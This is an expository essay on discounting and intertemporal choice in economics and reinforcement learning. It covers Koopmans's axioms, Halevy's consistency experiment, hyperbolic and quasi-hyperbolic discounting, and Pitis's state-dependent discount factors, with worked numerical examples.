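# Trading present against long-run value: when one fixed trade-off is possible and what it requires of an agent

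## Present value, later value and what a fixed trade-off would be

An agent that acts over time, whether a saver, a government or a computer program, has to weigh what an action yields now against what it leads to later. Economists call this intertemporal choice. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which a program learns to act by trial and error from numerical rewards, includes this trade-off in the definition of the task. Both fields usually represent it with a single number that sets how much weight a reward loses for each period of delay. The question is when such a fixed trade-off can express the agent's goals, and what else the agent needs when it can't, which might be a clock, a memory, a way to commit itself in advance, or knowledge of its environment.

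### One small choice

Suppose an agent can have 10 units of reward now or 12 units one period later, and nothing after that. Each option is a reward stream, a list with one reward per period: (10, 0) or (0, 12). To compare streams, the agent multiplies each reward by a weight and adds up the results. Under exponential discounting, the usual scheme, a reward t periods away has the weight γ^t, where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The stream (0, 12) is then worth 12γ, so the agent waits if γ is above roughly 0.83, where 12γ exceeds 10. For example, the agent waits when γ is 0.9, since waiting is worth 10.8, but takes the 10 when γ is 0.8, since waiting is then worth 9.6.

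With longer streams, a higher γ still makes the agent more patient, but more patience does not always push its choice in the same direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with two small forks at which an agent goes left or right. At one fork the agent goes left when γ is below 0.5 and right when it is above. At the other it goes left for very small and very large values of γ and right for those in between. The second pattern can arise with only three periods. Suppose the left branch gives a reward of 3 now and 16 two periods later, and the right branch gives 16 next period. Below γ = 0.25 the agent goes left for the immediate 3. Between 0.25 and 0.75 it goes right to get the 16 sooner. Above 0.75 it goes left again, because later rewards are discounted so little that the left branch's larger total outweighs the longer wait.

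The discount factor γ determines how far ahead such an agent looks. A reward of 1 in every period forever adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ), or 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) calls this number the effective horizon. It is roughly proportional to the time a reward takes to lose half its weight, which is between 6 and 7 periods at 0.9 and about 69 at 0.99. With equal rewards in every period, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond the horizon, so the rule of thumb in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that the discounted rewards remaining after that many periods are very small, is a loose one. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives a formula for the error from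 cutting the stream off at some date. By that formula, an agent that wants to neglect at most 1% of the largest possible total has to look 44 periods ahead at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99.

### Choices that change later choices

Most actions change what the agent can do next, which a list of rewards alone doesn't show. The standard model that includes this effect is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. The reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

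A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stationary policy looks only at the current state, ignoring the date and the past. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on. For the best policy, this value obeys a recursive equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = the largest, over all actions a, of r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

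A state's value is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows, under the action that makes this sum largest. In the choice above, taking the 10 ends the process, while waiting gives 0 and leads to a state worth 12. With γ = 0.9, the starting state is worth 10.8, the larger of 10 and 0 + 0.9 × 12.

With this equation, the agent does not have to list every possible future, because one number summarizes the value of everything that follows the next state. This works only if the agent will act on the same value when it reaches that state as it assigns to it today. An agent that knows the rewards and probabilities can also use the equation to calculate the values. It can start from any guess and apply the equation repeatedly, and each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Chen and colleagues show that the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in line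 with the effective horizon, so a more patient agent needs more computation.

### Three meanings of "fixed"

"Fixed trade-off" can mean a constant exchange rate between adjacent periods, which exponential discounting provides. With γ = 0.9, one unit next period is worth 0.9 units now, and one unit in period 51 is worth 0.9 units in period 50.

A fixed trade-off can also mean constant weights on a short-run total and a long-run total. For example, an agent might put 70% of the weight on its discounted reward and 30% on its long-run average reward per period. Or a fixed trade-off can mean that the agent keeps one rule for its whole life, so that it treats a one-year delay the same way at age sixty as it did at twenty.

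An agent can follow a fixed rule, or put fixed weights on two totals, without having a fixed exchange rate between adjacent periods. Under hyperbolic discounting, for example, the weight of a reward falls with delay as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. An agent can apply that rule every day of its life, yet its exchange rate between adjacent periods starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.67 and then 0.75 as the delay grows. The exchange rate also changes if an agent gives equal weight to two totals over the next ten periods, one with a discount factor of 0.5 and one without any discount. In that case it rises from 0.75 to 0.83 to 0.9.

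*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies agents that discount exponentially at every date, but with a factor that changes from date to date. Such an agent may abandon its own plan. A young person may foresee a change like this by watching older people. Suppose the agent must choose tomorrow between 10 units at once and 12 units a day later. With a factor of 0.9 today, it plans to wait for the 12. If its factor has dropped to 0.75 by tomorrow, the 12 are worth only 9 and it takes the 10.

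### Keeping to a plan

That agent dropped its plan although it learned nothing new about the rewards. People do this too. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) cites the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on the thirtieth day would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day. Blaming such reversals on the shape of the discount curve alone conflates three properties that the economist Yoram Halevy separates.

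Stationarity means that, judged from a single date, the ranking of two streams does not change when both are delayed equally. The economist Tjalling Koopmans stated it as an axiom about whole streams. Time consistency means that the agent ranks the same rewards the same way from different dates, so the plan it ranks best today is still the one it ranks best when it reaches tomorrow. Time invariance means that the agent applies the same rule at every date, counting delays from that date.

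Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, measures stationarity, time invariance and time consistency with three questions. Today, a person states the smallest sum in one week for which she would give up $100 now (A), and the smallest sum in five weeks for which she would give up $100 in four weeks (B). Four weeks later, she states the smallest sum in one week for which she would give up $100 immediately (C). If her preferences are stationary, A equals B; if they are time invariant, A equals C; and if they are time consistent, B equals C. Any two of these equalities imply the third.

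To prove the general case, suppose an agent is time invariant and time consistent, and today she is indifferent between $100 now and $105 in a week. By invariance, in four weeks she will be indifferent between $100 then and $105 a week after that. By consistency, she is already indifferent between those two payments today. So delaying both payments by four weeks leaves her indifferent, which is stationarity. The other two cases follow by the same kind of substitution, and *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) extends the reasoning to rewards that arrive at a random date.

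Halevy asked first-year students at the University of British Columbia these questions, with real money at stake. The last column of the table shows how the 117 students in the main experiment answered when the earlier payment was $100. The sums in the left column are made-up examples of each pattern.

| A, B, C | Stationary | Time invariant | Time consistent | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105, $105, $105 | yes | yes | yes | 41 |
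| $105, $102, $105 | no | yes | no | 12 |
| $105, $105, $108 | yes | no | no | 25 |
| $105, $102, $102 | no | no | yes | 15 |
| $105, $102, $108 | no | no | no | 24 |

No row can have exactly two yeses. The sums in the second row show the textbook case of present bias, in which a person discounts the step from now to next week more heavily than an equal step further off, and does so at every date. Only 3 of the 12 students in that row were biased in this direction. Of the 61 inconsistent students, 25 had given stationary answers at the start, so a questionnaire on a single day would not have predicted their inconsistency. The answers moved in steps of $1, and if a gap of $1 counts as no gap, the share of consistent students rises from 48% to 60%.

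The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the relation is as simple as it looks. In a blog post, he describes a man who likes a glass of wine occasionally but not every day. The man had none yesterday, will have none tomorrow, and knows he will have some in nine days. He prefers wine today to no wine today, but prefers no wine in ten days to wine in ten days. That breaks stationarity, yet he and his later self agree entirely about day ten. Time invariance fails, but only because day ten follows a day with wine. Schwarz concludes in *Time consistency and stationarity* that Halevy tacitly assumes separability, meaning that a reward's worth at one date does not depend on rewards at other dates. Halevy denies this in a footnote. His proof is valid for the dated payments it covers. But Schwarz is right that the wine drinker faces a different choice on day ten, and anyone who tests for invariance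 has to hold the surrounding days fixed. Schwarz argues that the implication no longer holds if the preferences are over whole histories, including the past, and invariance is restated to match.

An agent that keeps track of time can be consistent without using an invariant rule. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that knows its lifetime and gives equal weight to every reward up to its last day. Its window shrinks as it ages, but it never revises a plan. An agent that always counts only the current period and the next one follows a rule that never changes, but it can do very badly. Suppose it can take a prize once, worth 1/2 now, 2/3 next period, 3/4 the period after, and so on. It decides to wait one period for the 2/3. A period later it also counts the 3/4, so it waits again, and it keeps waiting forever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 plans to stop at 3/4 and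 does. Lattimore and Hutter add that programs for games such as chess often search a fixed number of moves ahead and seldom have this problem, presumably because few games have rewards arranged in this way.

### Reasons to give later rewards less weight

A later reward can count for less for several reasons, and a discount factor below 1 doesn't show which ones apply. One is pure time preference, which means caring less about a reward merely because it is further off. Callender (2022), in *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, says that philosophers commonly dismiss this as irrational, while economists accept it as long as it is exponential. Other reasons are less contentious, though they do not all support a constant factor. Some have nothing to do with delay itself. For example, a person who wants champagne on her birthday values it less the day after. The economist Robert Strotz, from whom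 Callender takes the example, treated this as a difference in the value of champagne on different dates and left it out of the discount function.

Discounting can also reflect the chance that the process ends. Suppose an agent is not impatient, but each period there is a 10% chance that everything stops for good. A reward t periods away then arrives with probability 0.9^t, so the undiscounted expected total equals the discounted total at γ = 0.9. The effective horizon of 10 periods is the expected lifetime. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that this equivalence holds only if the chance of stopping is the same everywhere. If a robot is more likely to break on stairs than on flat ground, a single γ can't represent the risk correctly.

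The risk can also change with time. Halevy suggests that some of his students distrusted the experimenter at first, and so wanted a lot of extra money to wait the first week, but thought that an experimenter who was still paying in week four would also pay in week five. Such a student's preferences are not stationary, but if things have gone as she expected by week four, she has no reason to change her answer. This is the case in the fourth row of the table.

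Extra income may also be worth less later because people may be richer by then. Callender notes that the first glass of water quenches a thirst and the next ones matter less, and the same goes for income. If an extra unit is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, and incomes grow by 2% a year, then a unit next year is worth about 0.98 of a unit today, even to someone who is not impatient. This discount disappears if incomes stop growing. Money, unlike the satisfaction it buys, also earns interest. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11% per period, and a γ of 0.99 to about 1%.

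Poor forecasts are a different kind of reason to discount. The same action in the same state can lead to very different totals, so a learning program's estimates of the distant future are noisy. A lower γ reduces the noise. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as common practice and notes that it biases the objective. Dewanto and Gallagher call such discounting artificial because γ is part of the solution method rather than the problem. An engineer who sets γ to 0.99 for this reason may care about the thousandth reward as much as about the first.

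## A consumer with one constant discount factor

Economics took the constant discount factor from a five-page article that Paul Samuelson published in 1937, "A Note on Measurement of Utility". Earlier writers on saving had worked with lists of motives, which Samuelson replaced with a single number. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) describes four motives that the Scottish economist John Rae named in 1834. In Rae's account, people save because they want to leave something to others and because they have learned self-restraint. They spend because life is uncertain (Rae thought this was why sailors and soldiers were so extravagant) and because a pleasure close at hand excites them.

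Samuelson assumed a constant discount rate to measure utility, as Fievet (2021) explains in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He imagined a person who receives a sum of money, spends it over a fixed period and earns interest on the rest until it is spent. If she discounts utility at a constant rate and maximizes the discounted total, she spends at an even pace when the interest rate equals her discount rate. At a higher interest rate she postpones some spending, so that the utility of her last dollar falls over time at a rate equal to the gap between the two rates. With a discount rate of 5% and an interest rate of 8%, it falls by about 3% a year. An observer who sees how fast her spending grows can then work out how quickly an extra dollar loses value for her as she spends more.

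Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize such a total, and he disavowed any connection between utility in his model and welfare. He also noticed that his consumer would stick to her plan even if she discounted afresh from each new date. Frederick and colleagues think that economists adopted the formula without evidence that it was true, largely because it was simple and looked like compound interest.

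### Five postulates about infinite streams

Koopmans (1960) gave the formula a foundation in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, although he too had a different aim. He wanted to know whether a few simple postulates about how a consumer ranks infinite streams imply that she is impatient.

Koopmans's first postulate, continuity, means that a slight change in a stream changes its value only slightly. Sensitivity means that first-period consumption affects at least some comparisons, which excludes a consumer who cares only about the distant future. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* applies the postulates to a social planner and interprets sensitivity to mean that every generation counts. Koopmans also assumes that a best and a worst stream exist.

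The constant discount factor comes mainly from separability and stationarity. Separability, which Koopmans calls the absence of intertemporal complementarity, means that whatever two consumption streams have in common does not affect the choice between them. In an example from Frederick and colleagues, a consumer choosing between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight must ignore where she ate last night and where she will eat tomorrow. Stationarity here means that if two streams begin with the same consumption, the consumer ranks them the same way after that first period is dropped and everything else is moved one period earlier.

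The formula follows in a few steps. Write a stream as (x₁, x₂, x₃, …). By separability, the consumer can judge the first period without looking at the rest, and the rest without looking at the first period. So the value of the stream depends on two numbers, one for x₁ and one for everything after it. By stationarity, she ranks the continuations as she would if they started now, so the function U that values whole streams can value the continuation too:

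U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …))

This form is recursive, like Bellman's equation, but the discount factor need not be constant, because V could still give the future more weight after a good first period than after a bad one. Ruling this out requires that the consumer's trade-off between the first two periods not depend on what happens later. Stationarity then extends this independence to the second and third periods, the third and fourth, and so on. Once every group of periods is independent of the others in this way, a standard theorem shows that the value of the stream can be written as a sum, v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + ….

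Stationarity also determines how the terms of the sum are related. If two streams are preceded by the same first period, the consumer compares them by v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + …, which must give the same ranking as v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …. Two sums that always give the same ranking can differ only in their unit and zero point. So v₂ is v₁ times some number γ, v₃ is v₂ times the same γ, and, writing u for v₁, the value of the stream is u(x₁) + γu(x₂) + γ²u(x₃) + ….

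We have not yet assumed that γ is below 1. This version of the proof comes from *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008), which also shows what happens when γ is 1 or more. If γ = 1, the equations force u to be the same for every level of consumption. If γ is above 1, the formula can describe a consumer who prefers cake to bread for any finite number of days but prefers bread forever to cake forever. Requiring the consumer to prefer any stream that is better in every period rules out this case, so γ must be below 1 and the consumer must be impatient. This result depends on the infinite horizon, because over a finite lifetime the sum makes sense for any positive γ.

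Koopmans's proof had a gap. He never said exactly which streams the consumer has to rank, and if she has to rank all of them, her utility cannot grow without limit. If it could, and γ were 0.9, consumption could rise fast enough for its utility to grow by a ninth each period. That growth would exactly cancel the discount, so the total would be infinite, and the stream would rank above every stream with a finite total. But there is no best stream among those with finite totals, because a little more consumption always improves one, and no worst stream among those with infinite totals. This leaves a break in the scale of values, which Koopmans had assumed was continuous. He claimed his result only for bounded streams, but speculated that it held more widely.

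Bleichrodt and colleagues fixed this by letting the consumer rank fewer streams. She must rank every stream that eventually becomes constant. She may rank others only if each is exactly as good as some constant stream and periods far enough away hardly affect her choice. Both conditions refer only to choices, so a researcher can state them without knowing γ or the utility function. Utility can take any continuous form, but discounting still has to outpace growth. If consumption can grow by 5% per period and utility is proportional to consumption, γ must be below 1/1.05, or about 0.952.

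For whole streams, the postulates leave only one possible γ. Choices between single payments can fit more than one, as Fievet notes, drawing on a later theorem by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. For example, a consumer with γ = 0.9 whose utility equals the payment makes the same choices between single payments as one with γ = 0.81 whose utility equals the payment squared. Offered 10 now or 12 next period, the first compares 10 with 10.8 and the second compares 100 with 116.6, so both wait. To infer γ from such choices, a researcher has to know or assume something about utility.

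### Why a plan needs a constant ratio

The postulates do not guarantee that the consumer will keep to her plan. *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* (Galperti and Strulovici, 2013) quotes Koopmans's warning that the postulates concern only the ranking that guides present decisions, and that his study does not cover later changes in this ranking. Robert Strotz had already studied in 1955 whether a consumer will keep to her plan.

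Let D(t) be the weight of a reward t periods away, with D(0) = 1, and suppose the agent uses the same D at every date. Today it trades rewards in periods t and t+1 at the rate D(t+1)/D(t). When period t arrives, those rewards are zero periods and one period away, so the rate is D(1). If the two rates differ, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards, as the agent whose discount factor dropped overnight did with the 10 and the 12. So the agent keeps every plan only if D(t+1)/D(t) equals D(1) for every t. If we write γ for D(1), then D(t) = γᵗ, which is exponential discounting.

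The argument depends on the agent using the same D at every date. An agent that assigns its weights to calendar dates, like Lattimore and Hutter's agent that knows its lifetime, can keep its plans with any weights, but it must keep track of the date.

Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio between successive discount factors is not constant. Suppose D(t) = 1/(1+t), and the agent can have 10 in one period or 15 in the next.

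| Periods until the 10 is due | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 15 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 15 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | either |
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.50 | 10 |

For an exponential discounter, the 15 is worth 1.5γ times as much as the 10 in every row, so it never switches.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed agents

A hyperbolic agent does better or worse depending on whether it can foresee its later choices and whether it can commit to a plan. Suppose the agent can have 11 now, 20 next period or 36 the period after that. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, these are worth 11, 10 and 12 today, so a naive agent plans to wait for the 36. Next period, though, the 36 is worth only 18, and the agent takes the 20. Strotz called a person who does not recognize this conflict a spendthrift.

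A sophisticated agent predicts that it would take the 20, which is worth only 10 today, so it takes the 11 at once. This is the smallest of the three payments, even though the agent predicted its own behavior correctly. If it could bind itself, perhaps by handing the decision to a trustee, it would get the 36. Since the 36 is worth 12 today, the agent would pay up to 1 unit more than the 11 it gives up. It would accept a trustee only today, because next period it would rather be free to take the 20. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.6 also plans to wait for the 36, and it follows that plan without a trustee or a forecast of its own choices.

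In some situations, only the discount between now and the next period matters. In *A General Theory of Time Preferences*, Ok and Masatlioglu (2003) show this for a standard bargaining game in which two sides take turns making offers. If both sides choose plans they will carry out, the outcome is the same for a wide range of discount curves that share this first discount.

### What people choose

Ok and Masatlioglu describe the best-known evidence against exponential discounting. Most people seem to prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in a year and a day to $100 in a year. No constant discount factor is consistent with both choices, whatever the utility of money. Economists often model such choices with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, in which the weights on successive periods are 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. β applies once to everything after the present, and δ applies again for each period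 of delay. Galperti and Strulovici cite estimates by David Laibson and colleagues of 0.7 for β and 0.95 for δ. With these values, a reward loses about a third of its value in the first period of delay and 5% in each period after that.

This is strong evidence against a single constant factor but weaker evidence for a hyperbolic curve. Rubinstein suggests that people treat today and tomorrow as different but see little difference between a year and a year plus a day, so in the second question they look only at the money. Daniel Read found that the total discount over a stretch of time depends on whether the question divides the stretch into parts. A researcher who compares a one-week delay with a one-year delay, both starting today, could mistake this effect for a falling discount rate. Rubinstein and Read each report experiments that favor their own explanation over hyperbolic discounting.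 No discount curve can produce a cycle of preferences, but Ok and Masatlioglu point out that both explanations allow one: a person could prefer $100 today to $250 in two weeks, $250 in two weeks to $200 next week, and $200 next week to $100 today.

The $100 and $110 questions also test only stationarity, because people answer both on the same day. To see whether people abandon their plans, a researcher has to ask them again later, as Halevy did. Money is also an imperfect stand-in for what people enjoy. Someone who accepts $110 tomorrow doesn't have to spend it then. And someone who can borrow and save at the same interest rate should take whichever payment is worth more at that rate, however impatient she is. Frederick and colleagues found that estimated discount rates varied enormously among studies and even within them. They attribute this partly to the methods and partly to the assumption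 that one rate applies to every kind of choice.

### Constant patience with changing tastes

A person may also change her mind because her tastes, rather than her patience, have changed. Strotz's argument, in the form above, leaves out this possibility, but Webb (2026) allows for it in *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility*. His main example is a public institution whose successive officials have different priorities but use the same discount rates.

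Webb compares stretches of time, using what he calls time tradeoffs. Suppose an official can temporarily improve a constant stream from a baseline to something she currently likes better. She might choose between having the improvement from 2040 to 2045 or from 2050 to 2056. Her answer depends only on how she discounts, because she gains the same amount per year in both cases. A successor who cares about parks instead of roads can answer the same question about parks. Webb's general version also covers improvements to two different streams that the official considers equally good.

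Time tradeoff invariance means that these comparisons stay the same when the decision date and both stretches move by the same amount. Together with some basic axioms, it is equivalent to using one fixed schedule of discount factors, even if tastes change. Time tradeoff consistency means that the comparisons also stay the same when only the decision date moves and the stretches keep their calendar dates. The axioms and both conditions together are equivalent to discounting at a constant rate. Strotz's argument gets the constant rate by requiring the consumer to keep to plans, whereas time tradeoff consistency restricts only how the consumer weights time.

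The United States government's recommended rate of 2% a year satisfies time tradeoff consistency, but the British rates do not, because they fall from 3.5% for delays of up to 30 years to 3% for 31 to 75 years and 2.5% beyond that. Suppose a project can yield a benefit of 100 in 80 years or 103 in 81 years, and each rate applies to the years in its range. At 2.5%, the 103 is worth 100.5 in year 80, so the later benefit is better. After 55 years, the two dates are 25 and 26 years away and the rate between them is 3.5%, so the 103 is worth only 99.5 and the earlier benefit is better. At a constant 2%, the later benefit is better both times.

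Even with a constant discount rate, plans may not last if tastes change. In Webb's model, officials apply their present tastes to the whole future, as if they would stay in office forever. An official who discounts at 2% can plan a park, and a successor with the same rate but different tastes can build a road there instead. With a constant rate, the model reduces to ordinary exponential discounting only when the utility function stays the same from one decision date to the next.

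### Is a constant factor a requirement of rationality?

One argument that it is relies on the threat of exploitation. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that a consumer whose tastes change is generally open to a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to her but together leave her poorer. Suppose the hyperbolic agent in the table owns a claim to the 10, due in nine periods. It will pay 0.3 to exchange this for the 15, due in ten periods, because it now values the 15 at 0.36 more. Nine periods later, it will pay 2 to change back, and it ends up with the 10 it started with, minus both fees.

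A sophisticated agent would refuse the first trade because it would foresee the second. The pump also works only on an agent that changes its ranking. An agent with calendar weights never changes its ranking, so it is safe from this pump even if its weights are far from exponential. The threat of exploitation is therefore a reason to be time consistent. A constant factor also requires the agent to be time invariant, and it is hard to see what is irrational about a person who treats a year's delay differently at sixty than at twenty.

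Separability is harder to defend as a requirement of reason. Samuelson wrote in 1952 that the wine he drank yesterday and would drink tomorrow could be expected to affect his choice between wine and milk today. Koopmans did not claim that the assumption was very realistic. Separability also prevents a consumer from caring about the pattern of her life, for example by preferring steady years to a mixture of wonderful and terrible ones with the same discounted total. A defender can describe the goods more finely, so that wine counts as a different good depending on whether she drank wine the day before. That can restore separability, but the consumer then has to remember what she drank.

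Frederick and colleagues add that people who depart from the formula do not necessarily violate any principle they think they should follow. So the axioms are better understood as describing one kind of agent, which keeps its plans, treats equal delays alike at every date, and has no preferences about how consumption in one period relates to consumption in another.

### Caring about later well-being

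Galperti and Strulovici go further and argue that exponential discounting is a defective way to care about the future. In their example, a person wins a trip to Hawaii that starts in two weeks. If the trip is worth 100 and γ is 0.9 per week, her well-being is 81 today and will be 90 next week. On one reading of the formula, she values the trip directly today but overlooks that she will look forward to it next week. On the other, she cares today only about this week's consumption and next week's well-being, so the trip matters to her only because it will matter to her next week. They compare the second reading to grandparents who care about a grandchild only because the child's happiness makes the parents happy.

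They think that a fully forward-looking person would give direct weight to her well-being at every future date. They prove that she can't be time consistent if she applies the same rule throughout her life. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.5 to her well-being next period and 0.25 to her well-being the period after. A reward next period has a weight of 0.5. A reward two periods away gets 0.25 directly and another 0.25 through next period's well-being (0.5 × 0.5), for a total of 0.5. Today she therefore prefers 15 in two periods to 10 next period, by 7.5 to 5. When next period comes, the 10 counts in full and the 15 counts half, so she takes the 10. She reverses her choice because she cares about later well-being both directly and through its effect on her well-being in between.

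If the direct weights on future well-being are vα, vα², vα³ and so on, the weights on rewards are exactly quasi-hyperbolic, with β = v/(1+v) and δ = (1+v)α. Galperti and Strulovici interpret v as how vividly the person imagines her future well-being. The estimates β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 correspond to v = 2.33 and α = 0.285, which give direct weights of about 0.67, 0.19 and 0.05 over the first three periods. On this account, present bias need not come from temptation or a special concern for the present, and someone who imagined the future more vividly would be less present-biased.

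The proof is sound, but a defender of exponential discounting can reject its premise. She sees next week's well-being as only a summary of the rewards that follow, so someone who gives weight to that summary and again to later summaries counts the same trip more than once. An exponential discounter also doesn't have to be shortsighted. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 periods away keeps 37% of its weight, even though it reaches today's value through 100 one-period steps. Galperti and Strulovici have a stronger case if well-being includes the pleasure or dread of looking ahead. Looking forward to a trip makes a week better, so the value of that week depends on what comes later, which violates separability.

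They say the inconsistency arises because, when the later date arrives, the person no longer counts the well-being her earlier self drew from the plan, since that period is over. If she can foresee this, she can bind herself in advance. Otherwise, to keep the plan, she has to remember what it was worth to her when she made it and still give that some weight.

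## A learning agent with one discount factor for every situation

Koopmans's consumer ranks streams whose contents are certain, but a reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions whose results depend partly on chance. A designer gives the agent a goal by giving it rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing the expected total of a single numerical reward. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, note that this total is typically discounted. Most programs apply the same discount factor in every state, but it is not obvious that a rational agent has to.

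### Seven axioms

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) derives discounting from seven axioms about how an agent ranks "prospects". A prospect is a starting state and a complete policy, which may depend on the past. The agent also ranks lotteries over prospects, such as a coin toss between two of them. Pitis assumes the ranking does not depend on the date or on how the agent reached the starting state. If part of the past matters, the designer can include it in the state.

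The first four axioms come from expected utility theory. An agent that prefers A to B does not also prefer B to A (asymmetry). If A is no better than B, and B is no better than C, then A is no better than C (negative transitivity). Mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, does not change which is better (independence). If A is better than B and B is better than C, then B is worse than a lottery that almost always gives A and otherwise gives C, but better than one that almost always gives C and otherwise gives A (continuity). An agent with such preferences acts as if it gave each prospect a number, its utility, and maximized expected utility.

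The other three axioms concern planning. The agent is indifferent between two policies that produce the same behavior from the starting state, even if they differ in situations that never arise. It ranks plans for what to do after an action the same way before and after taking that action (dynamic consistency). If it follows one policy for n periods and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows (horizon continuity), so what happens far enough in the future has almost no effect on utility.

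From these axioms Pitis derives a version of Bellman's equation:

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + γ(s, a) × (expected U of the next state under Π)

Here a is the first action and Π is the policy the agent follows afterwards. For a given state and action, dynamic consistency means that the agent ranks all later plans, and lotteries over them, the same way before and after it acts. Two utility scales that rank all lotteries alike can differ only in their zero point and their unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. The difference in zero points gives the reward R(s, a), and the ratio of the units gives γ(s, a). This ratio must be positive, but it can vary with the state and action. Koopmans excluded such variation with a separability assumption that Pitis does not make.

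### A robot that may break

The robot that is more likely to break on stairs than on flat ground has a discount factor that depends on where it is, because γ is its chance of surviving the period. Suppose that chance is 0.99 on flat ground and 0.90 on the stairs, and the robot cares equally about every reward it survives to collect. If it earns 1 per period on flat ground and stays there, its expected total is 1/(1−0.99), or 100.

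Now suppose the robot can take a one-period job on the stairs for a reward of 5. The job is worth 5 + 0.90 × 100 = 95, while staying on flat ground is worth 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the robot should decline. It should accept only if the reward is more than 10. With a constant γ, it would accept any reward above 1, whatever the value of γ, because it would discount the future equally after either choice.

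The weight of a reward ten periods away now depends on the route. It is 0.90 if the robot spends all ten periods on flat ground, 0.35 if it spends them on the stairs, and 0.56 if it spends five on each. Yet the robot never abandons a plan, unlike the agent whose discount factor dropped overnight. This is because the robot's per-period discount factor depends on where it is, so today's plan already uses the stairs' factor of 0.90 for every period it will spend there.

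In this case the designer can restore a constant discount factor by describing the environment more fully. She adds a "broken" state that yields no reward and that the robot can't leave. The robot has a 1% chance of entering it from flat ground and a 10% chance from the stairs. With γ = 1 everywhere, the robot makes the same choices as before. Under either description, the robot has to know how dangerous each place is.

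### Three paths along a cliff

The factor can also vary when there is no risk. In Pitis's main example, an agent walks along a cliff forever on a low, middle or high path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Staying on the low path forever has a utility of 100, the high path 50, and the middle path 0. Going straight down to the low path has a utility of 70 from the high path and 80 from the middle one. Waiting one period before starting down reduces these to 60 and 70.

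None of these preferences looks irrational, but no constant factor can reproduce them if the three paths are the only states. If the first period of waiting lowers a path's value by 10, the second lowers it by 10γ, the third by 10γ², and so on, for a total of 10/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 100. Staying on the high path forever would then be worth 70 − 100 = −30, and staying on the middle path 80 − 100 = −20, which reverses their order. Changing γ changes both values by the same amount, so the middle path is always worth 10 more than the high one.

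Pitis shows that the preferences fit the axioms if the discount factor for staying is 0.5 on the high path and 0.875 on the middle path. Waiting forever then lowers the utility by 20 on the high path and by 80 on the middle one, which gives the correct utilities of 50 and 0. The table compares the actual utilities with the best a constant factor of 0.9 can do.

| Periods of waiting before going down | High path, actual | High path, γ = 0.9 | Middle path, actual | Middle path, γ = 0.9 |
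|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 55 | 51 | 61.3 | 61 |
| 3 | 52.5 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 52.9 |
| Forever | 50 | −30 | 0 | −20 |

A constant factor of γ = 0.9 can reproduce the actual utilities if rewards depend on the agent's history. The reward for each successive period on the high path would fall from 25 to 13.9 to 7.7 and so on, and all rewards after the descent would shrink in the same proportion. The agent would then have to remember how long it has waited and on which path, whereas with varying factors it only has to know where it is.

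### Factors above 1

Pitis's axioms allow γ(s, a) to exceed 1 for some states and actions, which makes the future count for more. Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slips to the middle path half of the time and goes straight down from there. If the factor for trying to stay is 1.2, the utility X of this policy satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5X + 0.5 × 80), so X is 182.5. X is finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves each period, which more than offsets the factor of 1.2.

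Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 had already derived the same equation, but they concluded that the factor can't exceed 1. They assumed that every sequence of states and actions has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. An agent that kept repeating an action with a factor above 1 would violate this assumption. Pitis replies that an agent doesn't have to value sequences that can't happen, just as a chess player doesn't have to evaluate a game in which White plays the same opening move forever. Economists have relaxed the limit too. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes work by Stachurski and Zhang in which the factor only has to be below 1 on average in the long run.

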